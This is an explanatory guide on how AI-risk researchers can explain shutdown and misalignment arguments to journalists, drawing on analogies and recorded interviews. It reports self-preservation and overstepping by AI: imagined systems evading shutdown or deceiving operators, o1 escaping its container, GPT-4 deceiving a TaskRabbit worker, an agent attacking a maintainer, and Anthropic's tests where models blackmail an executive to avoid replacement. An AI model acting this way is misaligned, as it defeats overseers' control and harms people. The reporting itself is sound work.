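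However, the experiment measured people's opinions after one sitting, not their reasons. Someone who expects AI to wake up and rebel could give the same answers as someone who has followed the argument. The substitutes are meant to help with the reasons, but nobody has tested whether they do.

### Testing the usual comparisons

The phrase "AI is grown, not crafted" helps explain the step about training. To understand it, the listener only needs to know that ordinary programs consist of written instructions. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Nate Soares adds that if an AI tries to escape from a lab, nobody can find and change a line of code that instructs it to escape.

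Calling an AI system "grown" suggests that it is alive and developed by itself, and that nobody is quite responsible for it. But engineers choose the data, decide what to reward, and write the training program line by line. Once the phrase has helped the reporter see that there is no bad instruction to delete, it should be dropped, before the conversation turns to who is liable. García Martínez likes "grown, not built" because lawmakers can remember and repeat it, though they may repeat it to people who never hear the explanation. "Engineers write the training program, but nobody writes what comes out of it" is less catchy but harder to misread.

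The human taste for sugar illustrates how training can instil goals nobody intended. Early humans who enjoyed sweet and fatty food tended to eat well and have more children, so natural selection favoured the taste. People later invented foods like biscuits, and the same taste now makes people ill. Soares also points out that early humans would have eaten well whether they cared about having children or only about flavour, so watching them eat couldn't have shown which it was. Similarly, he argues, an AI that is helpful during training may have learned to help, or may have learned something that merely went along with helping.

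The comparison between evolution and AI training is demanding because a listener must accept evolution, know that it has no intentions, and see how training resembles it. Listeners may conclude that evolution wanted something and we disobeyed, or that AI will acquire animal appetites. A quick reporter may also point out that there are eight billion people, so natural selection seems to have produced what it selected for. *The evolution argument sucks*, a post on LessWrong, makes a subtler objection, that a drive may serve reproduction partly because it doesn't match that goal perfectly. The post still grants that no other analogy seems to make the same argument more defensibly.

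Soares and Yudkowsky themselves describe some of the differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection can shape humans only through a genome of about 750 megabytes, while training adjusts every number in an AI system directly. One model they discuss, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion numbers, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times the size of the genome. They think humans became friendly partly because the genome is so small, since building a real friend takes fewer instructions than building a perfect liar. They think training has less need of such shortcuts. A critic could argue instead that adjusting every number gives engineers more control than evolution had. Soares and Yudkowsky recommend using even narrow biological analogies "with care".

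The dog breeding analogy requires less biology. Breeders chose bulldogs for their flat faces and unintentionally produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Like AI training, breeding involves people who intend a result. But laboured breathing is a side effect, not a goal the dog pursues, so the researcher still has to explain how training could produce a goal. Whichever animal the researcher uses, they should drop the analogy when the reporter starts arguing about the animal.

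The gorilla comparison is about whether people could stop a more capable system. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends largely on what people do with their forests, and hardly any of the people damaging those forests hate gorillas. Soares uses chimpanzees to make a different point: a small difference between brains can lead to a huge difference in what a species can do.

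Both versions assume that people came out ahead of other animals because of intelligence, but a listener may instead credit language or thousands of years of shared knowledge. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities rose sharply for reasons specific to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and natural selection passes on only a slight change in the balance of traits. He therefore thinks the rise of human abilities is a bad analogy for AI progress.

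Apes also compete for rank, so the listener may imagine an AI that wants to dominate. Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection among AI systems would give them drives for dominance and self-preservation, and *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines his claim. But the five-step argument doesn't assume that AI has such drives. The worst flaw in the comparison with gorillas is that they didn't build humans, test them or choose what to reward. The researcher should drop the comparison if the reporter points this out or asks why an AI would be against us.

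Comparisons with nuclear weapons and pandemics show how serious the speaker thinks the danger is, but they don't help explain any of the five steps. The nuclear comparison can support a point about policy. Soares compares monitoring large data centres, which use as much electricity as a small city and are hard to hide, with the international oversight of nuclear facilities. The comparison is tempting because everybody knows enough to follow it, but it may leave the impression that AI is a weapon somebody fires, and it doesn't explain how AI could kill anyone.

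García Martínez limits the problem by opening with the 22-word statement, which mentions both dangers. She hands over the list of signatories, admits that she was uneasy to see the technology's makers on it, and asks what is driving their concern. The explanation follows at once. A researcher who can't be sure the explanation will follow, as in a short quotation, should leave out the comparison. Anyone who has used it should drop it when the reporter asks how AI could do such a thing.

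Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a packet of articles about catastrophic risks, one of which said AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The readers became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive. Alarming material may therefore worry people without persuading them of the claim the researcher is trying to explain. The study can't isolate the effect of the nuclear comparison, and Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of that shift.

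A reporter who can explain the point back only in terms of gorillas probably hasn't understood how it applies to AI, so it helps to ask for an explanation that doesn't use the comparison.

### Asking the interviewer to play the AI

To help a reporter think about how the system might respond to a shutdown, the researcher can ask what the reporter would do in its place. The reporter would be inside a computer with a job to finish, thinking much faster than the people outside. If the system thinks a thousand times faster than its operators, their ten-minute coffee break gives it almost a week to think.

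Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* puts all of humanity in this position. People discover that they live in a simulation run by less intelligent aliens, study them for what feels like millions of years, and escape. The exercise can work because reporters come up with the moves themselves and know they had no reason to exaggerate, whereas the same list from a researcher sounds like fiction.

Asking a reporter to imagine being a system locked in a box can steer them unfairly. They will bring a human's wish to get out, and the argument isn't supposed to depend on that wish. The instructions also assume that the system is faster and cleverer than people, which the reporter may doubt. Nobody plays the people trying to stop the system, so every move succeeds. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up a delivery or a bank's security check.

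In a fairer version, the researcher states the assumptions openly and gives the reporter a dull task: "You have to finish translating these files, somebody will switch you off at five, and you don't mind being off." The reporter may use only what such a system could really reach, perhaps an email account and some rented computers. Then they swap sides, and the reporter tries to stop the plan. If the reporter stops it easily, the researcher learns which advantage the reporter is counting on.

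Some interviewers don't want to do an exercise like this. Yudkowsky repeatedly tried to bring the podcaster Lex Fridman back to one. In the discussion *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, one listener thought Yudkowsky should have briefly answered Fridman's side points and then returned to his own. Another replied that at some point you have to drop it. Two attempts to return to the exercise are probably enough.

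### "Why not switch it off?": an invented exchange

In this invented example, a regional newspaper reporter who covers all kinds of news has an afternoon to write about AI. The reporter asks a researcher, "If it's so dangerous, why not switch it off?"

In the poor version, the researcher replies that a superintelligence would have goals and know you might switch it off, so it would have every incentive to stop you first. "So it would be afraid of dying?" the reporter asks. "No, it needn't even be conscious," the researcher says. "It's just instrumental convergence." The reporter writes down "every incentive to stop you" and moves on.

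The researcher didn't explain that a shutdown can get in the way of a system's task even if the system has no feelings about it. The reporter's question about fear was an accidental teach-back that revealed this gap. The reporter needed a reason why a machine would resist, and fear was the only one available. The researcher rejected that reason but gave a technical term instead of another explanation. The researcher also never said whether people can switch off the systems we have now.

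In the better version, the researcher says, "You can usually switch off today's systems. I'm worried about more capable ones," and then asks what the reporter's satnav does after a missed turn. The reporter says it finds another route, and agrees that it doesn't mind having to. "Companies are training AI systems to get round obstacles on much bigger jobs," the researcher says. "If somebody switches the system off halfway, the job doesn't get done, so that's an obstacle too. How would you put that to your readers?" The reporter tries, "It might dodge the off switch for the same reason my satnav goes round a closed road?" "It might," the researcher says, "but experts disagree about whether it would succeed."

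This time the first sentence answers the question. The reporter already accepts the satnav example, and the only new step is that switching the system off is an obstacle. The restatement is right, so they can go on to whether people could stop it. The satnav example won't help there, because a satnav can only choose between roads and can't affect its own off button. A reporter who objects that satnavs never resist has understood this step and is already asking about the next one.

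At 150 words a minute, a 20-second answer has room for about 50 words:

> Today we can usually switch an AI system off. But when you miss a turn, your satnav finds another route. Companies are training AI systems to get round obstacles on much bigger jobs, and being switched off is an obstacle. A capable system might learn to get round that too. Experts disagree about whether we'd manage to stop it.

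With two minutes, the researcher can add how engineers make these systems, a fuller example and the disagreement:

> We can usually switch off today's systems, and I'd like to keep it that way, but I'm worried about more capable ones. Engineers train these systems rather than writing them as a list of instructions. They give a system practice tasks, and a program adjusts it repeatedly so that it succeeds more often. It gets good at finishing jobs, but nobody can tell in advance what it'll do in a new situation. Your satnav finds another route when you miss a turn, without getting upset. Now suppose an AI system is doing a company's accounts overnight, and at midnight somebody goes to switch it off. Like a missed turn, that would stop it from finishing, so it might find a way round, perhaps by copying its work to another computer or telling the person it's nearly done. Today we'd probably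 catch that and fix it. That gets harder if the system is much better than we are at planning and persuading people, and we've come to depend on it. Then it might act before we'd decided to switch it off. People agree on how engineers make these systems but dispute the rest of what I've said. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton think we can limit what AI has the power to do, however clever it gets, and they'd be worth ringing. I hope they're right. I think there's a real chance that they aren't, but I can't give you a precise number, because nobody has seen a system that capable.

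An hour is long enough to check every step. The timings below are only a guide, and a reporter who already knows how training works can skip the explanation of training.

| Minutes | Subject | Go on when the reporter can say |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The 20-second answer, then what the reporter has heard and doubts | What they would need to hear to take the worry seriously |
| 10–20 | How engineers train a system | Why there may be no bad instruction to delete |
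| 20–30 | Unintended goals, with one comparison | How a system could learn something its makers didn't mean to teach |
| 30–40 | Shutdown as an obstacle, perhaps with the role-play | Why the system needn't fear anything |
| 40–50 | Whether AI will become that capable, and whether people could still stop it | What would have to outweigh people's advantages |
| 50–60 | The best case against the argument, and whom to call | Which step they find weakest |

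### Live on air

A live interview leaves no time to ask the presenter to explain the argument back, so the researcher has to test the explanation beforehand. AGU suggests practising on a friend or spouse with no science background, who can ask obvious questions and say which parts were unclear. On air, a researcher who listens for misunderstandings can tell from a question like "So it would be scared of us?" which step to explain next.

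*How to Talk to Journalists* recommends a technique that politicians use in television interviews, called "address, bridge, communicate, develop". Suppose the presenter asks whether AI will take her job. The researcher addresses the question ("It may well take some jobs"), bridges to the subject ("and companies want it to do them without supervision"), communicates the key point about shutdowns, and develops it with the satnav example.

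According to the same guide, this is probably too uncooperative for an ordinary interview. Even on air it has a drawback, because audiences have watched politicians do it for decades and recognise it. It is safest with questions outside the subject. The audience most wants an answer to the off-switch question, and a researcher who avoids it will seem to have none. The "address" part therefore has to be a real answer that would make sense if the presenter cut in straight afterwards. With AGU's own bridge, "Our research didn't look at that, but what we did find is this", the speaker at least admits to changing the subject.

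Live guests may also face unexpected opponents. Michael Silverman, a psychologist, told Zimmer about going on television to explain how a mother could come to kill her newborn. The programme had also invited three prosecutors, who cut him off, and he shut down entirely. An AI researcher can ask the producer who else will be on, and prepare one sentence that still makes sense if it is the only one they finish.

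### Saying how sure you are

AGU tells scientists to avoid phrases that imply doubt, such as "we think" and "it could be", and to focus on the consensus. That is reasonable for earth scientists discussing a question their field has largely settled, but AI risk has no such consensus, and a researcher who dropped every "could" would misinform the reporter. Still, AGU is right that the public hears "uncertainty" as "unknown", so it helps to say which part is uncertain. The two-minute answer does this by separating how engineers make AI systems, which nobody disputes, from what follows.

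Understatement can mislead a reporter. Louise Johnson, an evolutionary biologist, emailed a reporter that it was remarkable how clear a relationship another team had found in such noisy data. She meant this as a warning. According to Zimmer, the article presented her as an enthusiastic supporter of the finding and attributed to her a quotation she had never written. A researcher who doubts a claim about AI should tell the reporter, "I don't believe this yet."

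People who think the danger is great have the opposite problem. Soares complains that listeners hear him warning of a tiny risk worth some attention, when he thinks that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would be a death sentence. Someone who believes this should say so, while making clear that it is their own judgement and that others in the field disagree. Speakers should take the same care with numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% or more. Soares says that Hinton's own figure is nearer 50%, and that Hinton lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. He could honestly give either number, but a reporter who hears only one can't tell whether it takes other people's opinions into account.

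A researcher who doesn't know the answer should say "I don't know". *How to Talk to Journalists* accepts "No comment" as a blunt way to refuse a question, while AGU warns that it sounds as if the researcher is hiding something. A researcher who knows the answer but can't give it, perhaps because of an employment contract, can say so instead.

Silverman expects reporters to speak to colleagues who disagree with him, and advises scientists to take those colleagues' views into account. A researcher can go further by naming the sceptics and the step in the argument they reject, as the two-minute answer does with Narayanan and Kapoor. A reporter told only to "talk to some sceptics" would have to find them and would end up with whoever is loudest. With a name and a specific step, the reporter can ask the sceptic about the off switch, then call the researcher back with the reply.

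## Recorded interviews and where the explanation failed or held

Real hosts are less cooperative than the invented reporter in the satnav example. Recordings show how hosts respond when an answer leaves out a step, but not what the audience understood. A host who changes the subject may be satisfied, confused or short of time. The guests had all been explaining the argument for years, so a researcher giving a first interview will probably do worse. Some transcripts are machine-generated or edited, so their exact wording is weak evidence.

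### Klein's question about gradual correction

In October 2025 Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* interviewed Yudkowsky for 69 minutes in *How Afraid of the A.I. Apocalypse Should We Be?* Klein had discussed existential risk from AI in an earlier interview, where he called for public spending on safety research, so he wasn't new to the subject.

In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Cal Newport replays six of the exchanges to rebut them. In one, Yudkowsky describes a 16-year-old who told ChatGPT that he planned to kill himself. When the boy asked whether to leave a sign that somebody might notice, the chatbot told him not to. Yudkowsky's point was that no programmer chose this. Klein said he would bet that OpenAI had given the system rules against it, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was the problem. The explanation worked because Klein reached the next step himself.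 But one listener noticed that Yudkowsky never mentioned the boy's death, and thought most people telling the story would have. Leaving it out can distract the audience from how engineers train AI, because they are wondering what happened to the boy.

Klein then asked why Yudkowsky was so sure of catastrophe, pointing out that he hadn't called his book *If Anyone Builds It, There Is a One to Four Percent Chance Everybody Dies*. Yudkowsky called it a "straight line extrapolation". He said the system gets what it most wants, which isn't people living happily ever after. He added that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants.

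Like the gorilla analogy, the ant analogy shows how something could kill people without hating them, but Klein had asked about the odds. A listener who doubts that AI will be so far above people, or that it won't care about them, still doesn't know why Yudkowsky is confident of either.

According to people who discussed the programme online, Klein raised his best objection about halfway through. They say he argued that companies already get AI systems to do roughly what people want most of the time, and that continued feedback and gradual improvement might be good enough. This is harder to answer than "why not unplug it?" because, if the corrections work, there is never a hostile machine to defeat.

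A full reply has to explain why "roughly" isn't close enough and why correction would stop working. By these accounts, Yudkowsky mainly addressed the first point, arguing that today's language models, if they had great power, would aim for something quite different from what is good for people. Even a sympathetic listener found this poorly supported, since the chatbots people use seem reasonably nice. The conversation hardly touched on the second point.

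The missing step is that a more capable system might hide its faults or prevent retraining, for the same reason that it might avoid a shutdown. Correction works on chatbots because engineers can see a fault and retrain the system, and the chatbot can't stop them. Klein could still have replied that a system corrected at every stage would have no serious faults left to hide by the time it was that capable. They would then have had a specific disagreement about whether companies can remove faults faster than new abilities create them.

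Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, had supplied this step a month earlier in an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute (Bateman and Soares, 2025, *Will AI Kill Us All?*). Bateman said that people might naively expect repeated chances to learn by trial and error. Soares replied that people can learn plenty from weaker systems, because when one of them tries something forbidden, it fails. But at some point, he said, people will have to rely on a safety method with a system that could escape and seize resources if the method failed. This answer is easier to follow because Soares first grants that correction works, then explains when it would stop working.

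Klein also asked Yudkowsky what he would do with 15 years to prepare, and Yudkowsky said, "Build the off switch." Governments would track all the chips used for AI and keep them in a few data centres under international supervision, so that humanity could back off if it was lucky enough to get a warning. The answer needed only one more sentence, to explain that the switch is for stopping AI development before anyone builds a machine that nobody can switch off. Without that sentence, a newcomer may wonder what use an off switch is against such a machine, although Newport, who has a doctorate in computer science, worked out its purpose.

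### What listeners made of it

People who already worried about AI disagreed about how the interview had gone. One called it pretty much the ideal Yudkowsky interview for outsiders and planned to send it to sceptical acquaintances. This listener said Klein was sceptical but sympathetic, and covered the important points without getting stuck on any of them. Others on the same forum found the interview painful. One said Yudkowsky seemed not to respond to Klein's questions and instead turned to analogies with no obvious connection to them.

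A third opinion partly reconciles the other two. This listener thought Yudkowsky did better than in earlier interviews until Klein raised gradual correction, an idea he then seemed too disdainful of to engage with. According to forum members, many commenters on the video called Yudkowsky confusing or too fond of metaphors, though some blamed Klein for not understanding. One commenter explained that the evolution analogy is weak because most people accept evolution but rarely use it to reason, so the comparison persuades only those who already use evolution to explain other things.

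Online comments are weak evidence because commenters are self-selected, and most of those on the forum were guessing how somebody else would react. They describe only two individual outsiders, both at second hand. One was a fan of Klein's who couldn't follow the interview, and the other was somebody's boss, who had no fixed opinion beforehand and found it convincing. Nobody seems to have asked the boss to explain the argument back, so we don't know what convinced them.

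### A computer scientist who disagreed

Newport is a professor at Georgetown University who also covers AI for the *New Yorker*. A couple of weeks after the interview, he gave his podcast audience a fair summary of Yudkowsky's case and then rejected it.

He agrees that engineers train AI systems without knowing what they have made, and he explains this better than most. He asks his audience to imagine a language model as a series of tables where scholars annotate a text and pass it on, until the last table produces the next word. The scholars start as people off the street who guess badly, but after hundreds of billions of small corrections they guess very well. Nobody knows what rules they are using.

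Newport rejects the claim that AI systems have goals. He says the model only guesses words, and an AI agent is that model plus an ordinary program, written by humans, that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. He therefore calls agents unpredictable rather than uncontrollable, and compares them to a golden retriever with a weed trimmer strapped to its back.

Yudkowsky had given Klein an example that seems to show more than this. In a computer security exercise, OpenAI's model o1 had to get a file from a server that somebody had failed to start. The model found a way out of its own part of the system, started the server, and had it copy the file across. Newport thinks o1 had probably been trained on articles about this workaround and was filling in what usually comes next. This is a conjecture based on an online thread by engineers. Even if it correctly explains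 where the workaround came from, the system still got round an obstacle in a way its operators hadn't planned, and the argument about shutdowns depends only on that.

Newport also accuses Yudkowsky of describing o1 as if it wanted to free itself because it was unhappy. Yudkowsky doesn't mention unhappiness in the clips, but he does say the model "jumped out of the system" and decided to "steal" the file, which makes it sound like a prisoner. If he had said the model had a task to finish and the server was off, Newport would have had less to object to.

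Newport's main complaint is that the argument skips its first step, explaining how anyone could build a superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he compares Yudkowsky to a scientist who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how anyone could clone one. He thinks that people who spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence existed gradually forgot the "if". That is speculation about their psychology, and it wouldn't show that they are wrong, but the complaint about the missing explanation is fair. Someone who spends an hour on what a superintelligence would do, and hardly any time on whether people can build one, does little to address this kind of sceptic's doubts.

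Klein said that many people thought progress was slowing, that GPT-5 hadn't been the jump they expected, and that AI might turn out to be no bigger than the internet. Yudkowsky replied that he had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". He said he had been worried since 2003, when the leading methods weren't even neural networks.

Newport took this to mean that newcomers weren't allowed an opinion. Steven, an AI safety researcher who commented on Newport's essay, also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. But he took Yudkowsky to mean that AI researchers have changed methods before and will look for something else if language models stall. Yudkowsky's list of old methods fits this reading, but he left the listener to draw the conclusion, and the joke made it easy to draw the wrong one. He could have said, in about six seconds, "I expected this before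 language models existed, so I wouldn't stop expecting it if they stalled."

Even that sentence would only explain why a slowdown doesn't change his mind. Newport could fairly answer that someone who expected superintelligence in 2003 had even less reason to expect it then. Steven offers an argument that doesn't depend on language models. He says human brains work by some physical process, so engineers may eventually find a similar one, which they could speed up and copy on chips. Another commenter objected that something can be physically possible and still very far off, like mind reading, and that fusion power is always 15 years away. A newcomer could follow that disagreement without knowing anything about neural networks.

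Newport's case against superintelligence has not held up as well. He cited falling use of AI tools for writing whole programs in autumn 2025 as evidence of a plateau, but AI systems have become much better at programming since then. He also argued that a model trained on human text can't write code beyond anything humans have written, because it has never seen an example. But AI systems can also learn by practice. AlphaGo, which Soares mentioned to Bateman, beat the top human Go champion after practising against itself. A computer can score a game of Go, or check whether a program passes a test, without a human example to copy. Scoring a new design for an AI system is slower and more expensive, so Newport's objection still has some force there.

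Despite his expertise, Newport plainly misunderstood one of Yudkowsky's phrases. Klein first asked Yudkowsky what he meant by saying that AI is something people grow. Yudkowsky answered that engineers craft the technology for growing AI, "and then the technology grows the AI". This describes training, which Newport had just explained at length with his tables of scholars. But Newport took it to mean that each AI would build a smarter one, and presented it as Yudkowsky's only hint about where superintelligence would come from. The phrase misled him, and more teaching about how AI works would not have helped because he already knew it.

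The same listener can disagree with one step and mishear another, so a researcher who hears "he followed it and rejects it" should still ask about each step. Not all of Newport's supporters agree with him. *In Defense of Superintelligence* is a reply to the episode from dotterrer, who had used Newport's advice on work for nearly a decade.

### Which part comes first

Yudkowsky had a harder time two years earlier, in a 77-minute interview with the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk (Roberts, 2023, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI*). According to one listener's paraphrase in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023*, an online discussion thread, Roberts began by asking Yudkowsky why he thought AI would kill all of humanity. Yudkowsky asked Roberts to explain why it wouldn't, so that he could look for flaws in the explanation. Roberts had no strong argument, the listener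 said, and after the pattern repeated a couple of times, Roberts was still unconvinced. The listener, who mostly shares Yudkowsky's fears, called the interview a "train wreck".

One irritated listener's summary may be unfair to Yudkowsky. If it is accurate, he had a reasonable idea at the wrong time. It helps to know what a host believes, but Roberts had asked a question and may not have held any position. He suddenly had to defend one, in front of his own audience, against somebody who had thought about the subject for 20 years. Listeners also had their own doubts, which Roberts might never mention. And refuting every argument that AI is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous.

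The listener recommends preparing a five-minute explanation without jargon and trying it on people who know no mathematics or programming. Five minutes is about 750 words, or 150 for each of the five steps. The explanation also gives the host something to disagree with.

Two years later, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat let Daniel Kokotajlo start with a story. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and soon afterwards everything else. Douthat wanted to know what would happen and how fast, so they went through events roughly in order, covering jobs, wealth, robots and an arms race with China. About a third of the way through, Douthat remarked that they hadn't yet reached the part that was really bad for humanity.

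By then a listener could picture a company whose AI systems do research faster than anyone can check it. Kokotajlo said that people can't easily tell an AI that follows its rules from one that only pretends to. Douthat asked whether that was true now, why nobody could tell, and where the AI got its real goals. Researchers hope for these questions, and Douthat asked them because the story had given him a reason to care about the answers.

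Kokotajlo said that no line of code contains an AI's goals. He compared the AI to a call-centre worker, who seems to want to solve your problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. In the scenario, the company grades its AI systems on how impressive their research is and punishes only the lies it catches, so they learn to succeed and to look honest. Most people have dealt with a call centre, so the comparison is easier to follow than one with natural selection. Its weakness is that a call-centre worker had wants before taking the job. Douthat could have asked where an AI would get any, and the answer would again be training.

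Telling the argument as a story makes it easier to follow but gives little reason to believe each event. Kokotajlo said that once AI automates programming, research will speed up, and that AI could go from something like today's systems to superintelligence in a year or less. Douthat didn't question this and asked about unemployment. Newport criticises *AI 2027* for this step because he sees no explanation of how a system that is better at programming would design something better than itself.

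### What the host already knows

Douthat objected when the story reached a subject he writes about. He said that even a perfect robot factory designed by a superintelligence would need land and supply chains, and that zoning rules alone would slow it down. When Kokotajlo asked how much slower, Douthat guessed five to ten years. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but said he expected it to go substantially faster, because governments afraid of losing to China might set up special zones with no red tape.

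This exchange went better than the one on EconTalk, although in both the guest asked the host a question. Kokotajlo had already given his own view, and he asked for a number, which Douthat readily gave. Afterwards both knew that they disagreed by a few years and why. But they were arguing about when robot plumbers would arrive, and a ten-year delay wouldn't settle whether people could control the superintelligence that designed the robots.

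Bateman had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it shows in the interview. When Soares used the example of the ants, Bateman replied that people damage the natural world mostly by taking over habitats rather than by hunting. This was in effect an unprompted teach-back, and it showed he had understood that the AI in the argument needs no malice. His example was also better than the ants because habitat loss happens on a large scale. When Soares used the word "alignment", Bateman stopped to define it for his audience.

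He then asked why people couldn't treat an escaped AI like a terrorist group or a cartel, watching it through intelligence services and attacking it. The rest of the argument depends on this question. Early humans, he said, had nobody smarter watching them, ready to press a red button, whereas an AI would have people watching it.

Bateman asked what police and armies could do once they were paying attention. Soares admitted that people might recover from some early escapes, then pointed out that companies had connected AI to the internet as soon as they could, though that last point did not address the question. Bateman himself then suggested that a superintelligence might design a disease worse than any in nature. Soares said there were other possibilities too, and added that somewhere between today's systems and minds that think 10,000 times faster than people, there is a point after which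 losing control is permanent.

This assumes that someone can build such minds, and it leaves open whether an AI would pass that point before anybody stopped it. Bateman moved on to what other researchers think, and they never returned to the cartel. The explanation held up well on why an AI might harm people it doesn't hate. It was weaker on why people couldn't stop it, the question on which Field's survey found that safety researchers' views differed most from everyone else's.

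A well-prepared host can make a guest seem clearer than he was. Bateman supplied a definition, an example and a weapon, and a researcher who relied on that kind of help would struggle with a breakfast presenter. Klein knew the subject too, but he wasn't easy to satisfy, because he could ask a question that the usual answers don't cover. Hosts also test the steps in the argument that they know something about. Douthat tested land use and Bateman tested national security, but neither pressed much on the technical step that bothered Newport. A researcher can't rely on the host to find the weakest step, and may have to point it out.

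### Length and editing

Douthat's episode ran for 59 minutes, ten fewer than Klein's and 18 fewer than Roberts's, and it reached the question of where an AI's goals come from with the host still following. So an extra quarter of an hour doesn't rescue an interview that starts badly, though four hours might. The listener who disliked the EconTalk interview thought Yudkowsky did much better in a four-hour conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, posted on a forum as *eliezer on the lunar society podcast*. But the listener mainly credits Patel's greater knowledge and better questions, and their effect can't be separated from that of the extra time. Long conversations also suit a different audience. Jasmine Sun, in *daniel kokotaljo*, recommends Douthat's interview to people who want less technical detail and Kokotajlo's appearance with Patel to those who want more.

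Even a caveat stated clearly in a long interview may not reach the headline. Kokotajlo told Douthat early on that the future is hard to predict, that *AI 2027* was only one scenario, and that his current guess was more like 2028. The *Times* headlined the transcript "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", which conveyed his uncertainty only with a question mark. This is hard to avoid when a scenario has a year in its name, and readers who remember only the year will think he was wrong when it passes.

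A journalist can also do the explaining. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) recommends a podcast in which Ben Bradford of NPR presents Grace's case for existential risk, as part of a series on possible causes of doom. The podcast also includes proposals from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Grace had long wanted more good short accounts of the subject and had kept putting off writing one. Bradford's account is a little over half as long as the Klein interview.

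In a programme like this, the journalist can reorder the steps, cut a digression and add a missing definition after the interview, whereas a guest in conversation has to get all of that right the first time. The journalist also has to understand the argument well enough to rebuild it, which is more demanding than the teach-back a researcher would ask for.

Grace says she is thrilled with the result. Her account of hundreds of earlier conversations suggests that she is generous to journalists, but she would probably notice if a step of her own argument were wrong. She is a poor judge of whether a newcomer could follow the argument, because she already knew every step.

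## Using experiments and real incidents as evidence

Two of the incidents Yudkowsky described to Klein really happened. A chatbot told a boy not to leave a sign, and OpenAI's model o1 found a way around a server that was switched off. Because these events were real, Klein and Newport could argue about what they meant without having to imagine them.

An observed event shortens the argument because the listener can check it instead of having to imagine it. To follow Alexander's example of a pi-calculating machine, a reporter has to picture a superintelligence, give it a strange goal and work out what it would do. If the example is a real break-in, the reporter can call the company that was broken into.

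An experiment or incident helps a reporter grasp only the step of the argument it bears on. If a reporter has an 80% chance of grasping each of the five steps, an event that makes them certain to grasp one step raises their chance of following the whole argument from 33% to 41%. If they have only a 30% chance of grasping one step and an 80% chance for each of the others, their chance of following the whole argument starts at 12%, and an event that raises the weak step to 95% brings it to 39%. It therefore helps to find out which step the reporter is missing before choosing an event.

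### From thought experiments to events

For years researchers had only hypothetical cases, such as the pi machine and Sable, and role-plays in which a man played the AI. Language models gave them real AI systems to test. In one early story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. The *New York Times* used the story in an article called "How Could AI Destroy Humanity?"

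*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out two facts that people often leave out when they describe GPT-4 getting a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. First, a human researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. Second, OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how many hints the model received. A reporter who learns this after publishing the story will be slower to trust the next example they're given.

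By 2026 researchers could also point to events outside the laboratory. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that submitted code to the software library matplotlib. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him, which they interpret as an attempt to make him change his mind. They ran their own experiments to find "concrete anchor points" for threats that are otherwise abstract. Researchers can repeat and vary an experiment, which they can't do with an accident, but they also choose its conditions, which is what critics of the best-known experiment object to.

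### The blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it called agentic misalignment, in which AI agents act against the people they work for. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team placed 16 language models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model could read and send email and was assigned to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was about to adopt a more global outlook, that it would immediately replace the model with a newer version, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. To discourage milder responses, the team also told the model that the decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them wouldn't change their minds.

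A response counted as blackmail only if another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged it to be attempted blackmail and a simple program found the right email address and threatening words in it. Claude Opus 4 met both conditions in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the team left out the threats to the model and its goal, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

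Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes the team's statement that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. In a more extreme version of the experiment, a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most models did. The team called that setup "extremely contrived" and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

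Anthropic had run a similar test on Claude Opus 4 alone and published it in May 2025. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the rate in its headline as "84% of rollouts". Anthropic used "rollouts" to mean runs of one invented scenario, but a newcomer would take the word to mean product launches and could conclude that most of Anthropic's launches end in blackmail.

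### What reporters kept and lost

Nolan, who covers technology for *Fortune*, kept most of the important context. She told readers that the company was fictional and that Anthropic had deliberately limited the models' choices. But she called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest blackmail rate, while iAfrica reports much lower rates. In adapted versions of the test, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick used blackmail 12% of the time, OpenAI's o3 9% and its o4-mini 1%. Anthropic's team had left the two OpenAI models out of the main results because those models misinterpreted the original prompts.

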